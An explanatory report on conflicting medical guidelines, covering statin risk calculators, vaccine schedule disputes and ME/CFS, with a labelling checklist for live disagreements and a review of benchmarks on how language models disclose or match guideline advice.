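The American Heart Association has described the 5 percent threshold for statins in two ways. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, tell doctors to "initiate" a statin starting at that level. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) says doctors should consider one after talking to the patient. Two raters could mark the same answer differently if they checked it against different pages, even though both pages summarise the same guideline.

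The panel chose 3 percent by comparing the heart attacks and strokes that statins prevent with the diabetes they cause. In trials, a moderate-intensity statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by about 35 percent. Among 95 people who each have a 3 percent risk, about three would have a heart attack or stroke over ten years without treatment, and the drug would prevent about one. The panel estimated that treating about the same number of people causes one case of diabetes, nearly always in someone who was already close to it. Above 3 percent, the drug prevents more heart attacks and strokes than the number of diabetes cases it causes. High-intensity statins raise blood sugar more, so the two numbers are equal at a risk of about 7 percent.

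This calculation counts one case of diabetes as equal to one heart attack or stroke, though the panel acknowledged that they are not equally severe. The cut-off is therefore partly a value judgement, as with mammograms. A panel could defend a lower cut-off if it thought diabetes much less harmful than a heart attack or stroke, or a higher one if it gave weight to the nuisance of taking a daily pill.

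### Which old cut-off does 3 percent replace?

Secondary accounts differ on which old risk threshold corresponds to the new 3 percent. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), a digest for doctors, describes 3 percent as roughly equivalent to the former 7.5 percent. The guideline matches it to the former 5 percent, based on how many people reach each threshold. Among 70 million American adults whose treatment would depend on their risk score, 26 million score at least 5 percent on the old calculator and 25 million score at least 3 percent on PREVENT. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, a pocket version of the guideline, also matches 3 percent to the former 5 percent.

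The epocrates mistake is easy to make. In the old guideline, 7.5 percent was the best-known cut-off because the firm recommendation began there, while 3 percent in the new guideline is where a doctor should begin to consider a statin. Average risk scores can mislead in the same direction. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that 50,123 primary care patients averaged 7.5 percent on the old calculator and 3.6 percent on PREVENT.

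The guideline's own conversion is also approximate. Cutting the old cut-offs by 40 to 50 percent turns 5 percent into 2.5 to 3 percent and 20 percent into 10 to 12 percent, which fits the new groups well. But it turns 7.5 percent into 3.75 to 4.5 percent, which is below the new cut-off of 5 percent. Someone who barely qualified for a firm recommendation in 2018 will therefore often no longer qualify in 2026.

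In Murphy and colleagues' data, 2,080 people were in the old intermediate-risk group. Under PREVENT, 1,272 of them stayed intermediate, 306 moved to a higher group, 448 dropped to borderline and 54 dropped to low. About 4.5 percent of the 448 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, so PREVENT had placed them correctly.

### One patient, four calculators

A 62-year-old woman takes a drug for high blood pressure. She has no diabetes, does not smoke and has an LDL cholesterol of 130 mg/dL. If she scores 8 percent on the old American calculator, PREVENT would typically give her between 4 and 4.8 percent.

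The USPSTF's 2022 statin recommendation still uses cut-offs designed for the old calculator. It covers people aged 40 to 75 with at least one risk factor, such as high blood pressure. NICE's 2023 guideline uses a British calculator called QRISK3, and the 2025 update from the ESC and the European Atherosclerosis Society uses another, SCORE2.

| Body | Calculator | Her score | Advice for her |
|---|---|---|---|
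| American societies, 2018 (replaced) | Pooled cohort equations | 8% | Start a statin, after a discussion |
| American societies, 2026 | PREVENT | 4 to 4.8% | Consider a statin, after a discussion |
| USPSTF, 2022 | Pooled cohort equations | 8% | Grade C: offer selectively (grade B starts at 10%) |
| NICE, 2023 | QRISK3 | Needs its own calculation | Offer a statin at 10% or more; below that, do not rule one out if she wants it |
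| European societies, 2025 | SCORE2 | Needs its own calculation | At 2% to under 10%, consider a statin, since her LDL is above 100; at 10% or more, recommend one |

For this woman, the two current American recommendations amount to nearly the same advice, that a statin is a reasonable choice to discuss with her doctor. The European advice agrees if her SCORE2 result is under 10 percent, and NICE's agrees if her QRISK3 result is under 10 percent. The bodies seem far apart when only their cut-offs of 2, 3, 5, 7.5 and 10 percent are compared.

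A chatbot could easily match a score to the wrong guideline. Her USPSTF grade depends on the old calculator, where she scores 8 percent, so the correct grade is a C. If the chatbot instead compared her PREVENT score of about 4.5 percent with the USPSTF cut-off of 7.5 percent, it would wrongly tell her that the USPSTF does not suggest a statin. It could also make the opposite mistake, comparing her 8 percent with the new American cut-offs and telling her to start a statin without delay.

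No fixed conversion can remove the problem, because the calculators do not estimate the same thing. QRISK3 includes angina and mini-strokes as well as heart attacks and strokes, so more events count toward the same woman's risk. SCORE2 gives different results for the same person in different parts of Europe, because death rates from heart disease vary between countries. The version of PREVENT used for statin decisions covers heart attacks and strokes. Another version adds heart failure, and the AHA/ACC's 7.5 percent cut-off for blood pressure drugs is based on that one. A person therefore has two ten-year PREVENT scores, and using the wrong one in an answer could change the advice.

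The USPSTF and the 2026 guideline still differ. On PREVENT's scale, the USPSTF's grade B recommendation would start at roughly 5 to 6 percent, close to the 5 percent at which the American societies firmly recommend statins. Its grade C recommendation would start at around 4 percent, while the societies begin considering statins at 3 percent. The difference affects people who scored between about 5 and 7.5 percent on the old calculator. The societies would discuss a statin with these people, and the USPSTF makes no recommendation for them.

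The 2026 guideline and the USPSTF's recommendation are much further apart on younger people. A 45-year-old might have a ten-year risk of 2 percent and a 30-year risk of 11 percent. The 2026 guideline considers a statin reasonable for him, while the USPSTF's recommendation, which uses only ten-year risk, gives no support for one. Blumenthal and colleagues argue that arteries narrow over decades, so waiting until ten-year risk is high means treating the disease late. They also acknowledge that nobody has run randomised trials of statins in people with a ten-year risk below 3 percent, because such trials would take too long, and they grade the evidence for their recommendation as limited. Converting between the calculators would not remove this disagreement, because it is about treatment.

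### How many more Americans became eligible

Published estimates of the 2026 guideline's effect range from 3 million fewer adults to nearly 25 million more. All of them use data from NHANES, a national health survey, and they differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports either a fall or a rise in the number of people recommended a statin, depending on which recommendations are counted. Among people for whom the guidelines firmly recommend a statin, changing the calculator while keeping the cut-off at 7.5 percent removed 10.4 million. Lowering the cut-off to 5 percent brought back 7.4 million, leaving a net loss of 3.0 million. When the count also included everyone for whom a statin is merely reasonable, the total rose by 20.8 million instead.

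Two other estimates come from research summaries by the American College of Cardiology. *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* reports that Anderson and colleagues found 21.5 million newly eligible adults. *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* reports that Sayed and colleagues found nearly 25 million. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest increase.

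| Study | Who was counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, firm recommendations only | Adults aged 30 to 79, including statin users and people with heart disease | 3.0 million fewer |
| Diao and colleagues, with weaker recommendations added | The same | 20.8 million more |
| Anderson and colleagues | Adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease | 21.5 million newly eligible |
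| Sayed and colleagues | Adults without cardiovascular disease who take no cholesterol drug | Nearly 25 million more |
| Spitz and colleagues | Adults aged 30 to 79 with complete test results | 11.2 million more |

Spitz and colleagues' figure is lower than the others because they included only people with complete data. Their sample represents 77.8 million adults, compared with 180.2 million in Diao and colleagues' study. In Spitz and colleagues' sample, the eligible share rose from 39.8 to 54.3 percent. The same rise among 180.2 million adults would be about 26 million people, slightly more than the other studies found.

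Even summaries of the same study can report different results. The American College of Cardiology's summary reports that Anderson and colleagues found 88 million adults eligible for statins, nearly two-thirds of those without cardiovascular disease. CP3's *Anderson's statin study makes national headlines*, from Anderson's research centre at the University of Pittsburgh, gives 87.5 million, or 56.6 percent.

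Most of the newly eligible people are at low risk in the short term. HealthDay's *87.5 Million U.S. Adults Now Eligible for Statins Under New Guidelines* (2026) puts their average ten-year risk at 3.1 percent, about half that of the people who already qualified. Sayed and colleagues found that 16 million adults aged 30 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10 percent and a ten-year risk under 3 percent. The guideline has no trial evidence for this group. The headline that over 20 million more Americans should take statins overstates the advice, because for most of them the guideline calls a statin reasonable and leaves the choice to a discussion.

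Diao and colleagues also found that, under the firm recommendations, the share of Black adults who qualify fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. They think this is probably because the old calculator assigned Black adults a higher risk and PREVENT leaves race out. They support removing race from the calculator, but warn that it could widen a gap in treatment, because Black adults die of cardiovascular disease more often and are already less likely to get the statins that guidelines recommend.

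### What an accurate disclosure says

The 62-year-old woman might ask a chatbot whether she needs a statin, mentioning that her doctor gave her a score of 8 percent last year. An accurate reporting answer could read: "Your 8 percent probably comes from an older calculator. The newer one, PREVENT, would likely put you between 4 and 5 percent, and at that level the American heart societies suggest discussing a statin. The USPSTF still uses the older score, and at 8 percent it also leaves the decision to you and your doctor. Their advice to you is much the same, even though their cut-offs look different."

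A worse answer would tell her that experts disagree, because the heart societies start at 3 percent and the USPSTF at 7.5. Both cut-offs are correct and attributed, so a rubric that gave points for naming two bodies and quoting their cut-offs would give this answer full marks. But she would wrongly believe that the two bodies disagree about her treatment. To catch this, a rater has to use the calculator behind each percentage to work out what each body would advise for the same patient.

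The man with a reading of 134/84 needs to know that the guidelines disagree about treatment as well as definitions. If his blood pressure stays where it is for six months, the AHA/ACC would have him start a drug and the ESC would not. An answer that said only that American and European bodies define hypertension differently would be correct, but it could leave him thinking that they disagree only about the name.

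## What counts as a live disagreement

Someone has to label each test question before anyone grades an answer to it. The label records whether there is a live disagreement, meaning that qualified medical bodies currently maintain conflicting guidelines, and not because one guideline is out of date or covers different patients. As the blood-pressure and statin guidelines show, a labeller who compares only the published numbers will often mislabel the question.

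### Recommendations as rules

A labeller can write almost any recommendation as a rule with a condition and an action. For example, the USPSTF's advice on mammograms becomes "if a woman is aged 40 to 74 and at average risk, screen her every two years." Two rules, C₁ ⇒ A₁ and C₂ ⇒ A₂, conflict when a patient could meet both conditions but no course of action would satisfy both A₁ and A₂.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) built a program that checks for this automatically. They applied it to twelve Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart failure and kidney disease. Language models turn each recommendation into a rule, and a theorem prover tests whether the conditions of two rules can both be true of the same patient. The actions conflict if one rule allows a drug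 and the other prohibits it.

The program sorts conflicts by how the two conditions relate. The examples below use eGFR, a measure of kidney function that falls as the kidneys fail.

| Type | How the conditions relate | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Identical | With an eGFR below 15 or on dialysis: continue the SGLT2 inhibitor, or stop it | 37 |
| Implication | One group lies inside the other | Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30; avoid it below 45 | 115 |
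| Local | The groups partly overlap | Recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor in diabetes with an eGFR of 30 to 45; do not use one in people with symptoms of low blood pressure | 2,442 |

Local conflicts make up 94 percent of these pairs, although the paper's abstract gives 90.6 percent. Few are likely to be disputes between experts. The specialists who recommended the drug for failing kidneys were probably not thinking of patients with low blood pressure, and might well agree to withhold it from those patients. When two rules merely overlap, a labeller should ask whether each body would stand by its rule for a patient who meets both conditions.

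The metformin pair is not a conflict under the definition above, because a doctor who withholds metformin from a patient with an eGFR of 25 follows both rules. Xie and Du's formulas include a milder category for pairs like this, where the rules differ about a drug but neither allows what the other forbids.

The dispute between the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians (ACP) over mammograms would probably fall into the milder category too, since the ACP does not forbid screening at 43. But their advice can still lead to different care for a woman with no firm view, so a labeller should ask what care she would receive under each body's advice. The difference disappears for a woman who already wants screening, so a test question should make clear whether the patient has stated a preference.

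### Matching the patient and the decision

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, use a stricter standard. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between older and newer guidelines from the same organisation. A checking model was told to accept a pair of recommendations only if both named the same disease, patient population, stage or severity, and decision point. Its instructions rule out pairs that only overlap, such as old advice on "complicated diverticulitis" and new advice on draining a pelvic abscess, which can be a complication of diverticulitis.

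This strictness suits their purpose of testing whether a model knows what a guideline recommended in a given year. If the newer text covered a narrower group, the advice might have changed because the patients were different.

The same rule, however, would exclude good cases if applied to two separate bodies. The USPSTF's recommendation covers women aged 40 to 74 and the ACP's covers women aged 40 to 49, so the populations do not match, but a 43-year-old woman is in both. Matching each text to the patient in the test question works better. The labeller checks that both texts explicitly cover this person, at this severity, facing this decision. This check still excludes false comparisons, such as one body's threshold for starting a blood pressure drug with another's treatment target, or risk scores from two different statin calculators.

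Labellers also need to read more than the sentence that contains the recommendation. Xie and Du checked 565 rules their program had extracted and found that 80.1 percent matched the source exactly. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could lose the condition that the patient has type 2 diabetes and appear to apply to everyone. A person reading only a search result or quoted excerpt could easily make the same mistake.

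### Superseded guidelines

NICE's current guideline on chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) reversed its predecessor by rejecting graded exercise therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as primary treatments, according to *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026), which describes a question-answering system for the illness. Graded exercise therapy increases a patient's activity in fixed steps, and CBT is a talking treatment.

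Articles and web pages that cite the old guideline still circulate. A chatbot that set the old guideline against the new one would present one organisation's change of position as a dispute. Chen's test set avoids this by separating questions about revision history from questions about guideline conflict. An answer can still mention the reversal, which may help a patient whose doctor learned the old advice.

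Only the issuing body or its successor can retire a guideline, even if another organization publishes a newer one. The American Cancer Society's 2015 advice on mammograms is therefore still current, even though the American College of Physicians considered it too old to include in its review.

A guideline is harder to classify when nobody has withdrawn it but new evidence may have made it outdated. The American Academy of Family Physicians set its blood pressure target in 2022, two years before two large trials supported lower targets. A labeller cannot tell from the 2022 text whether the academy would still defend its target. If the academy has restated the target since the trials, the disagreement is live. Otherwise, the labeller should mark the academy's position as unconfirmed and keep the question out of the test set until someone can check.

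### Cost and local conditions

Two countries may accept the same evidence about a scan but give different advice because one decides that it cannot afford to offer it. This is not a live disagreement, because their experts agree on what the scan does for a patient. A good answer would still tell the patient what her own country offers. To identify such cases, a labeller can ask whether each country's guideline body would adopt the other's advice if it had the other's budget, hospitals and patients.

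Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Denmark leaves the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, out of its national programme, while Finland, Norway and Sweden recommend it for all infants. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) explains that the four countries had a similar amount of rotavirus disease before the vaccine. Denmark's stated reason was the purpose of its programme, not cost. The programme aims to prevent death and lasting harm, and with hospital treatment rotavirus killed about one child in Denmark every five years. The other three countries gave weight to preventing hospital stays, and rotavirus caused more than a thousand of those a year in Denmark.

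Local conditions explain part of the difference between Denmark and the United States, which began recommending the rotavirus vaccine in 2006. Denmark's figures, scaled to the American population, would be at least 55,000 hospital stays and about 11 deaths a year. Before the vaccine, the United States had 55,000 to 70,000 hospital stays and 20 to 60 deaths a year. Rotavirus was deadlier in the United States, but hospitalization rates were similar. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether preventing hospital stays is a good enough reason to vaccinate every infant. That is a difference in values, so it can be a live disagreement.

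Denmark's decision was also about what a national programme should include. Whether a parent in Copenhagen should buy the vaccine privately is a different question, and a chatbot should not treat the vaccine's absence from the programme as advice against buying it.

Guidelines can differ because of cost without the difference being local. The ACP considers cost when it writes a guideline and the USPSTF does not, but both advise doctors in the same country, so different budgets would not explain a disagreement between them.

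### Chronic fatigue syndrome in Britain and Germany

NICE's current guideline on ME/CFS appears to conflict with the findings of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG). IQWiG found a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy, according to Chen, whereas NICE rejected it as a primary treatment. Both had appraised the same study, the PACE trial, so the difference comes from how they judged the evidence rather than from either country's resources.

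It is less clear whether the two positions conflict. IQWiG assesses evidence, and a finding that a treatment has some short-term benefit is not a recommendation to use it. A doctor could stay consistent with both positions by accepting that finding and offering CBT to help a patient cope with the illness, but not as the primary treatment. The positions would conflict on whether CBT should be a patient's main treatment if IQWiG or a German guideline recommends it for that purpose.

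Labellers need to check graded exercise separately. Chen's system lists it as another point of conflict between NICE and IQWiG, but the German finding Chen describes is about CBT. A body that sees some benefit in one of these treatments may not support the other.

Two bodies might also use the name ME/CFS for somewhat different groups of people. Six sets of diagnostic criteria, published between 1991 and 2021, are still in use, and a person can meet one set without meeting another. A test question should describe the patient's symptoms, including whether she gets worse after exertion, so that the labeller can check whether both bodies meant their advice for patients like her.

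Chen's system also records disputes over diagnostic criteria and disease names. Under the definition used here, these count as guideline conflicts only if they change what a doctor would do. The competing definitions of hypertension, for example, did not by themselves change a patient's treatment.

### The US dispute over childhood vaccines

Until 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) had gone 30 years without breaking from the childhood vaccine schedule of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC developed the schedule with a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In June 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, dismissed every member of ACIP and began appointing replacements.

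On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule without going through ACIP. It reduced the number of diseases covered by routine recommendations from 18 to 11 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*, 2026). Every vaccine stayed on the schedule, but some, such as those for rotavirus and influenza, went from being recommended for all children to "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents decide after talking to a doctor. Three weeks later the AAP published its own schedule. *Proposed Revision of the Federal Child and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (Campos-Outcalt, 2026) describes it as essentially the one that ACIP last endorsed in 2024.

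On 16 March a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule, the appointments to ACIP and the new members' votes. The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the committee, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. In October the appeal judges questioned the legal basis for suspending the appointments, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026) reports that in early December the committee was still frozen and Kennedy had not seated replacements.

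The federal recommendations from before June 2025 therefore remain in place, as CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations* explains. But on 10 August President Trump signed a new order. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) sets out recommendations much like those in the suspended schedule and directs agencies to advance them as far as the law allows.

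The federal government now has two positions on the rotavirus vaccine. The CDC schedule in force recommends it for all infants, as the AAP does, while the president's order leaves it to shared decision-making. A chatbot that says the CDC schedule and the AAP disagree would be describing the suspended version of the schedule, and one that says the government and the AAP agree would be leaving out the president's order.

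The order and the AAP's schedule conflict because an infant whose parents have no firm view gets the vaccine under the AAP's advice but may go without it under the order. Both texts are current, so the "live disagreement" label depends on whether both come from qualified bodies.

The order is based on an assessment by federal health officials, who argued that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than comparable countries, and that leaving more choices to parents could restore trust. The Congressional Research Service found that the assessment had almost no information about American health care, and no detailed analysis of the harm if the diseases became more common. The assessment also cited no study showing that changing a vaccine's category would lead more people to vaccinate. It falls well short of the Institute of Medicine's standard for a guideline.

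This is best described as a political dispute between the government and the medical societies, rather than a live disagreement between qualified bodies. An answer to an American parent should still mention the order, because it may affect what the parent hears from officials, and should explain that the order has not replaced the CDC schedule and that the main medical societies reject the change. In Denmark, a qualified body did decide against routine rotavirus vaccination, but it analysed Danish data and was deciding for Danish children.

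### Who decides that a body is qualified

The simplest method is a fixed list of bodies whose guidelines count. Labellers who use it will agree with one another, and nobody can remove a body from the list after seeing which answer it favours. The list is also easy to maintain. Chen's system keeps its record of disputes in a plain-text file that a specialist can edit when a guideline changes.

But a body can change after the list is drawn up. Any sensible list from 2024 would have included ACIP. By the end of 2025 Kennedy had replaced all of its members, and a labeller still using the 2024 list would have given its votes the same authority as before.

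The alternative is to judge each body on its methods, its members' expertise and their conflicts of interest. The Massachusetts court did some of this when it found that only about 6 of ACIP's 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026), from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist. The committee's charter requires such expertise, so the court already had a standard to apply. A labelling team would often have less guidance, and its members' opinions about vaccines could influence the result.

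A strict standard would also exclude organizations that patients are likely to hear from. If a labelling team excluded the radiologists for lacking a systematic review, as the ACP did, it would discard the advice of the doctors who read the mammograms.

Conflicts of interest are even harder to use as a test. *AAP-Led Coalition Calls on Congress to Fund Public Campaigns*, in The Defender, a campaign outlet critical of vaccines, reports that the AAP, the ACP and seven other groups have all received money from vaccine makers. Kennedy gave such ties as his reason for excluding the AAP and other societies from advising the CDC. Campos-Outcalt, who criticised the January schedule in a medical journal, disclosed a new financial relationship with a vaccine maker as the article went to press.

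These ties are a reason to examine the societies' advice more closely. But if any tie disqualified a body, the ACP would be excluded from the mammography dispute because of money from vaccine makers. It is more useful to check whether people without the same interest reached the same conclusion. For the AAP's schedule, a labeller could start with the ACIP members who endorsed nearly the same recommendations in 2024 and check what interests they had declared.

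A dated list with published rules for entry combines the strengths of both methods. The team should finalize the list before seeing any AI answers, and review whether a guideline body still belongs on the list when that body replaces most of its members or abandons its usual process. The USPSTF, half of whose members are new, is due for review now.

### A checklist for labellers

1. Write down the patient, the decision and today's date. If either text does not cover this patient at this decision point, there is no conflict.
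2. Work out what each body would have the doctor do, assuming that the patient has no firm view. If one course of action satisfies both, there is no conflict, even if the cut-offs or disease names differ.
3. If the rules only partly overlap, ask whether each body would stand by its advice for this patient. If one has simply left out an exception, label the pair "missing exception".
4. Check whether the issuing body has replaced or withdrawn its text, or a court has suspended it. If so, label the pair "superseded" or "suspended". If major new evidence has appeared since, look for a restatement.
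5. Ask whether budgets, health services or disease rates fully explain the difference. If so, label it "local".
6. Check both bodies against the dated list. If one is a public authority that does not meet the entry rules, label the pair "political dispute" and record the legal status of its advice.
7. If the pair passes every check, label it "live". Save the two passages and set a date to check them again.

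## How language models answer when guidelines disagree

The most direct test of disclosure would be to ask models questions on which guidelines currently disagree, then record whether each answer names the bodies that issued them and gives their positions. Few researchers have done this. Most have compared models' answers with one body's advice, or tested whether models can distinguish current from outdated advice.

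An early test concerned mammograms for women aged 75 and over, on which American guidelines differ. The USPSTF finds too little evidence to advise women of this age, while the American Cancer Society recommends continuing as long as a woman is likely to live another ten years. For *Evaluating ChatGPT's Accuracy in Providing Screening Mammography Recommendations among Older Women* (2024), Braithwaite, Karanth and colleagues put questions and patient cases to ChatGPT three times each. A panel of experts judged the answers appropriate on 11 of 17 items, inappropriate on three and unreliable on two, and could not agree on the remaining item.

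The panel graded the answers on clinical judgement, content and consistency across the three versions. Disclosure was not a criterion, so an answer could count as appropriate without mentioning that guidelines differ. ChatGPT has changed so much since January 2024 that the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Matching the USPSTF

Johnson and Gaissmaier tested far more models and topics. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026 on all 142 USPSTF recommendations. Three models were in both rounds, so the total was 35. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn each recommendation into a question from someone the recommendation covers, such as a 70-year-old man with a history of smoking who asks about screening for an abdominal aneurysm. The prompt added that the person wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice. A grader model checked each answer against the USPSTF's advice twice,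 and the match rates below cover only the answers that got the same verdict both times.

In 2025, 55.1 percent of answers matched, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 66.9 percent. In 2026, the average rose to 67.7 percent, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reached 87.8 percent. The weakest model that year, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, scored 50.4 percent. The three models tested in both rounds scored about the same each time, so the improvement came from newer models.

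| USPSTF grade | Recommendations | Match rate, 2025 | Match rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (offer) | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B (offer) | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C (offer selectively) | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D (discourage) | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I (too little evidence) | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

Perhaps surprisingly, models did best on C, the least definite of the four recommendations. Johnson and Gaissmaier explain that models usually give cautious answers that leave the choice to the patient and doctor, which is also what the USPSTF advises for a C. Even without any information about the USPSTF, a model could score well on these eight recommendations by telling everyone to talk to their doctor.

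The I statements lower the average a great deal because there are so many of them. Without them, the 2026 match rate would be about 86 percent. A model that recommends the service or advises against it does not match an I statement. This is a problem for contested care, because another body may give firm advice where the USPSTF gives none. A model that told a healthy woman of 76 to continue with mammograms would be following the American Cancer Society's advice but would probably count as a mismatch.

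Models matched the USPSTF's positions more often when the researchers asked for a letter grade instead of advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each gave the right letter for 134 of the 142 recommendations (94.4 percent), and the median model in 2026 got about 81 percent right. Models again had the most trouble with the I grade. The mismatch in ordinary answers therefore seems to come more from how models phrase advice than from errors about what the USPSTF recommends.

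### Disclosure and empty hedges in one class

To find out why answers failed to match, Johnson and Gaissmaier had a grader model sort them into four classes. The first three were for answers that recommended the service, recommended against it, or stated that there was too little evidence. The fourth was for answers that equivocated or encouraged the user to seek more information or advice, and it included 98 percent of answers in 2025 and 84.7 percent in 2026.

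The 2025 models equivocated on almost everything in the list, so ongoing disagreements cannot explain rates this high. For example, a pregnant user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about counselling to support breastfeeding, which the USPSTF grades B. The model listed the benefits, told her the decision was personal and encouraged her to discuss it with her healthcare provider, but it named no medical body. The grader model counted this answer as both matching the USPSTF and equivocating. Nearly all of the matching answers in 2025 must also have been counted as equivocating.

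The prompt caused some of the equivocation. When the researchers removed the wording about non-binding, hypothetical advice, the share of equivocating answers in 2026 fell from 84.7 to 50.8 percent. Few people who ask a chatbot about a mammogram say they want hypothetical advice, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Match rates changed little on average, but the top two models swapped places, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 87.8 to 80.6 percent and GPT-5.5 rising from 81.3 to 87.8 percent. In contrast, adding examples to the prompts raised the share of equivocating answers to 98.1 percent.

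The equivocating class would include answers that a patient would find very different. If the 43-year-old woman asked about a mammogram, a reporting answer that gives the positions of the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians would go into this class because it does not choose between them. "Guidelines vary, ask your doctor" would go there too. A resolving answer might also go there if the grader model gave more weight to the disagreement than to the conclusion. The ignoring answer, "At 43 you should have a mammogram every two years," would count as a clear recommendation and as a match.

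Johnson and Gaissmaier acknowledge that presenting several conflicting views differs from sending the user elsewhere for them, but they count both as equivocation because neither gives the user a definitive recommendation. The fall in equivocation between 2025 and 2026 could therefore reflect fewer empty hedges, less disclosure or both. They also leave open whether the standard should be the USPSTF, another authority or human clinicians.

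### ConflictMedQA and outdated advice

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would accept two recommendations that contradict each other. Its test, ConflictMedQA, starts from 195 recommendations in current guidelines on HIV and diabetes. For each one, the researchers wrote an altered version to stand in for outdated advice. Some alterations changed a number, such as the blood sugar level at which a doctor diagnoses diabetes. Others swapped one treatment for another, or changed which patients the advice covered or how doctors should deliver the care. Still others made the advice stronger or weaker, for example by turning "may consider" into "should recommend".

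A language model then wrote patient scenarios around both versions. Each version had one neutral scenario and ten with an added detail that might sway a judgement, such as the patient's own diagnosis or social circumstances. This gave 195 × 2 × 11 = 4,290 scenarios. The model under test had to endorse or reject the advice in each.

The seven models, all from 2024, often endorsed advice they should have rejected. GPT-4o endorsed 90 percent of the current advice but rejected only 39.5 percent of the altered advice. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92 percent and rejected 27.8 percent. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected the most altered advice, at 80 percent. GPT-4o had the highest average of the two rates, about 65 percent, but a model that endorsed everything would have averaged 50 percent.

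Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs in which the model endorsed both versions ÷ pairs in which it endorsed at least one

Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34, and larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92 percent of the current versions and 72 percent of the altered ones, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least 64 percent of pairs.

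Some of these double endorsements are defensible. In 53 of the 195 pairs, the two versions differ mainly in strength, and a doctor who follows "should recommend" is also doing what "may consider" allows. But the average ratio was highest for changes in how to deliver care (0.55) and in which treatment to use (0.53), where the two versions are harder to reconcile.

The researchers invented the altered recommendations, so the right response was to reject them. ConflictMedQA does not test real disagreements between guidelines, in which a model would have to present both sides. But it suggests one way a model could come to ignore such a disagreement. A chatbot might agree with a patient who mentions only the USPSTF's advice, and also with one who mentions only the American College of Physicians' advice, without telling either patient about the other body. Newer models may agree less readily than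 those of 2024.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was retrieval, in which a program searched the 195 current recommendations for two relevant passages and added them to the model's prompt. The second was preference training, in which they trained the model to favour the current advice over the altered advice.

Retrieval alone made two of the smaller models more contradictory. The conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70 for Meta's Llama-3-8B and from 0.34 to 0.40 for Ministral-8B. Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieving the current advice may have made these models more likely to accept an altered version that resembled it. Combining the two remedies lowered the ratios to 0.26 and 0.10.

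The store contained the correct recommendation for every scenario, and training continued until the models could pick the current version of every pair. They still made mistakes when the same advice appeared inside a patient's story.

Preference training is suited to correcting outdated advice because one version is wrong. If a developer applied it to the mammography dispute, marking the USPSTF's advice as preferred and the American College of Physicians' as rejected, the model would learn to give answers that ignore the disagreement.

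### Naming the source

To disclose a disagreement properly, a model must know which body recommends what. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, found that models are much better at recognising advice than at naming its source. They collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor applied it. Eight models, including the one that wrote the conversations, then had to identify the recommendation and give its guideline's title.

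The models identified between 71.1 and 89.6 percent of the recommendations, but gave the right title for only 3.6 to 29.7 percent. GPT-5 gave the most correct titles. Most models did best on guidelines from Britain, the United States and the World Health Organization (WHO). GPT-5 beat the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on titles from most places, but not on those from mainland China. Four of the eight models could not name any guideline from a small European society for digestive disorders.

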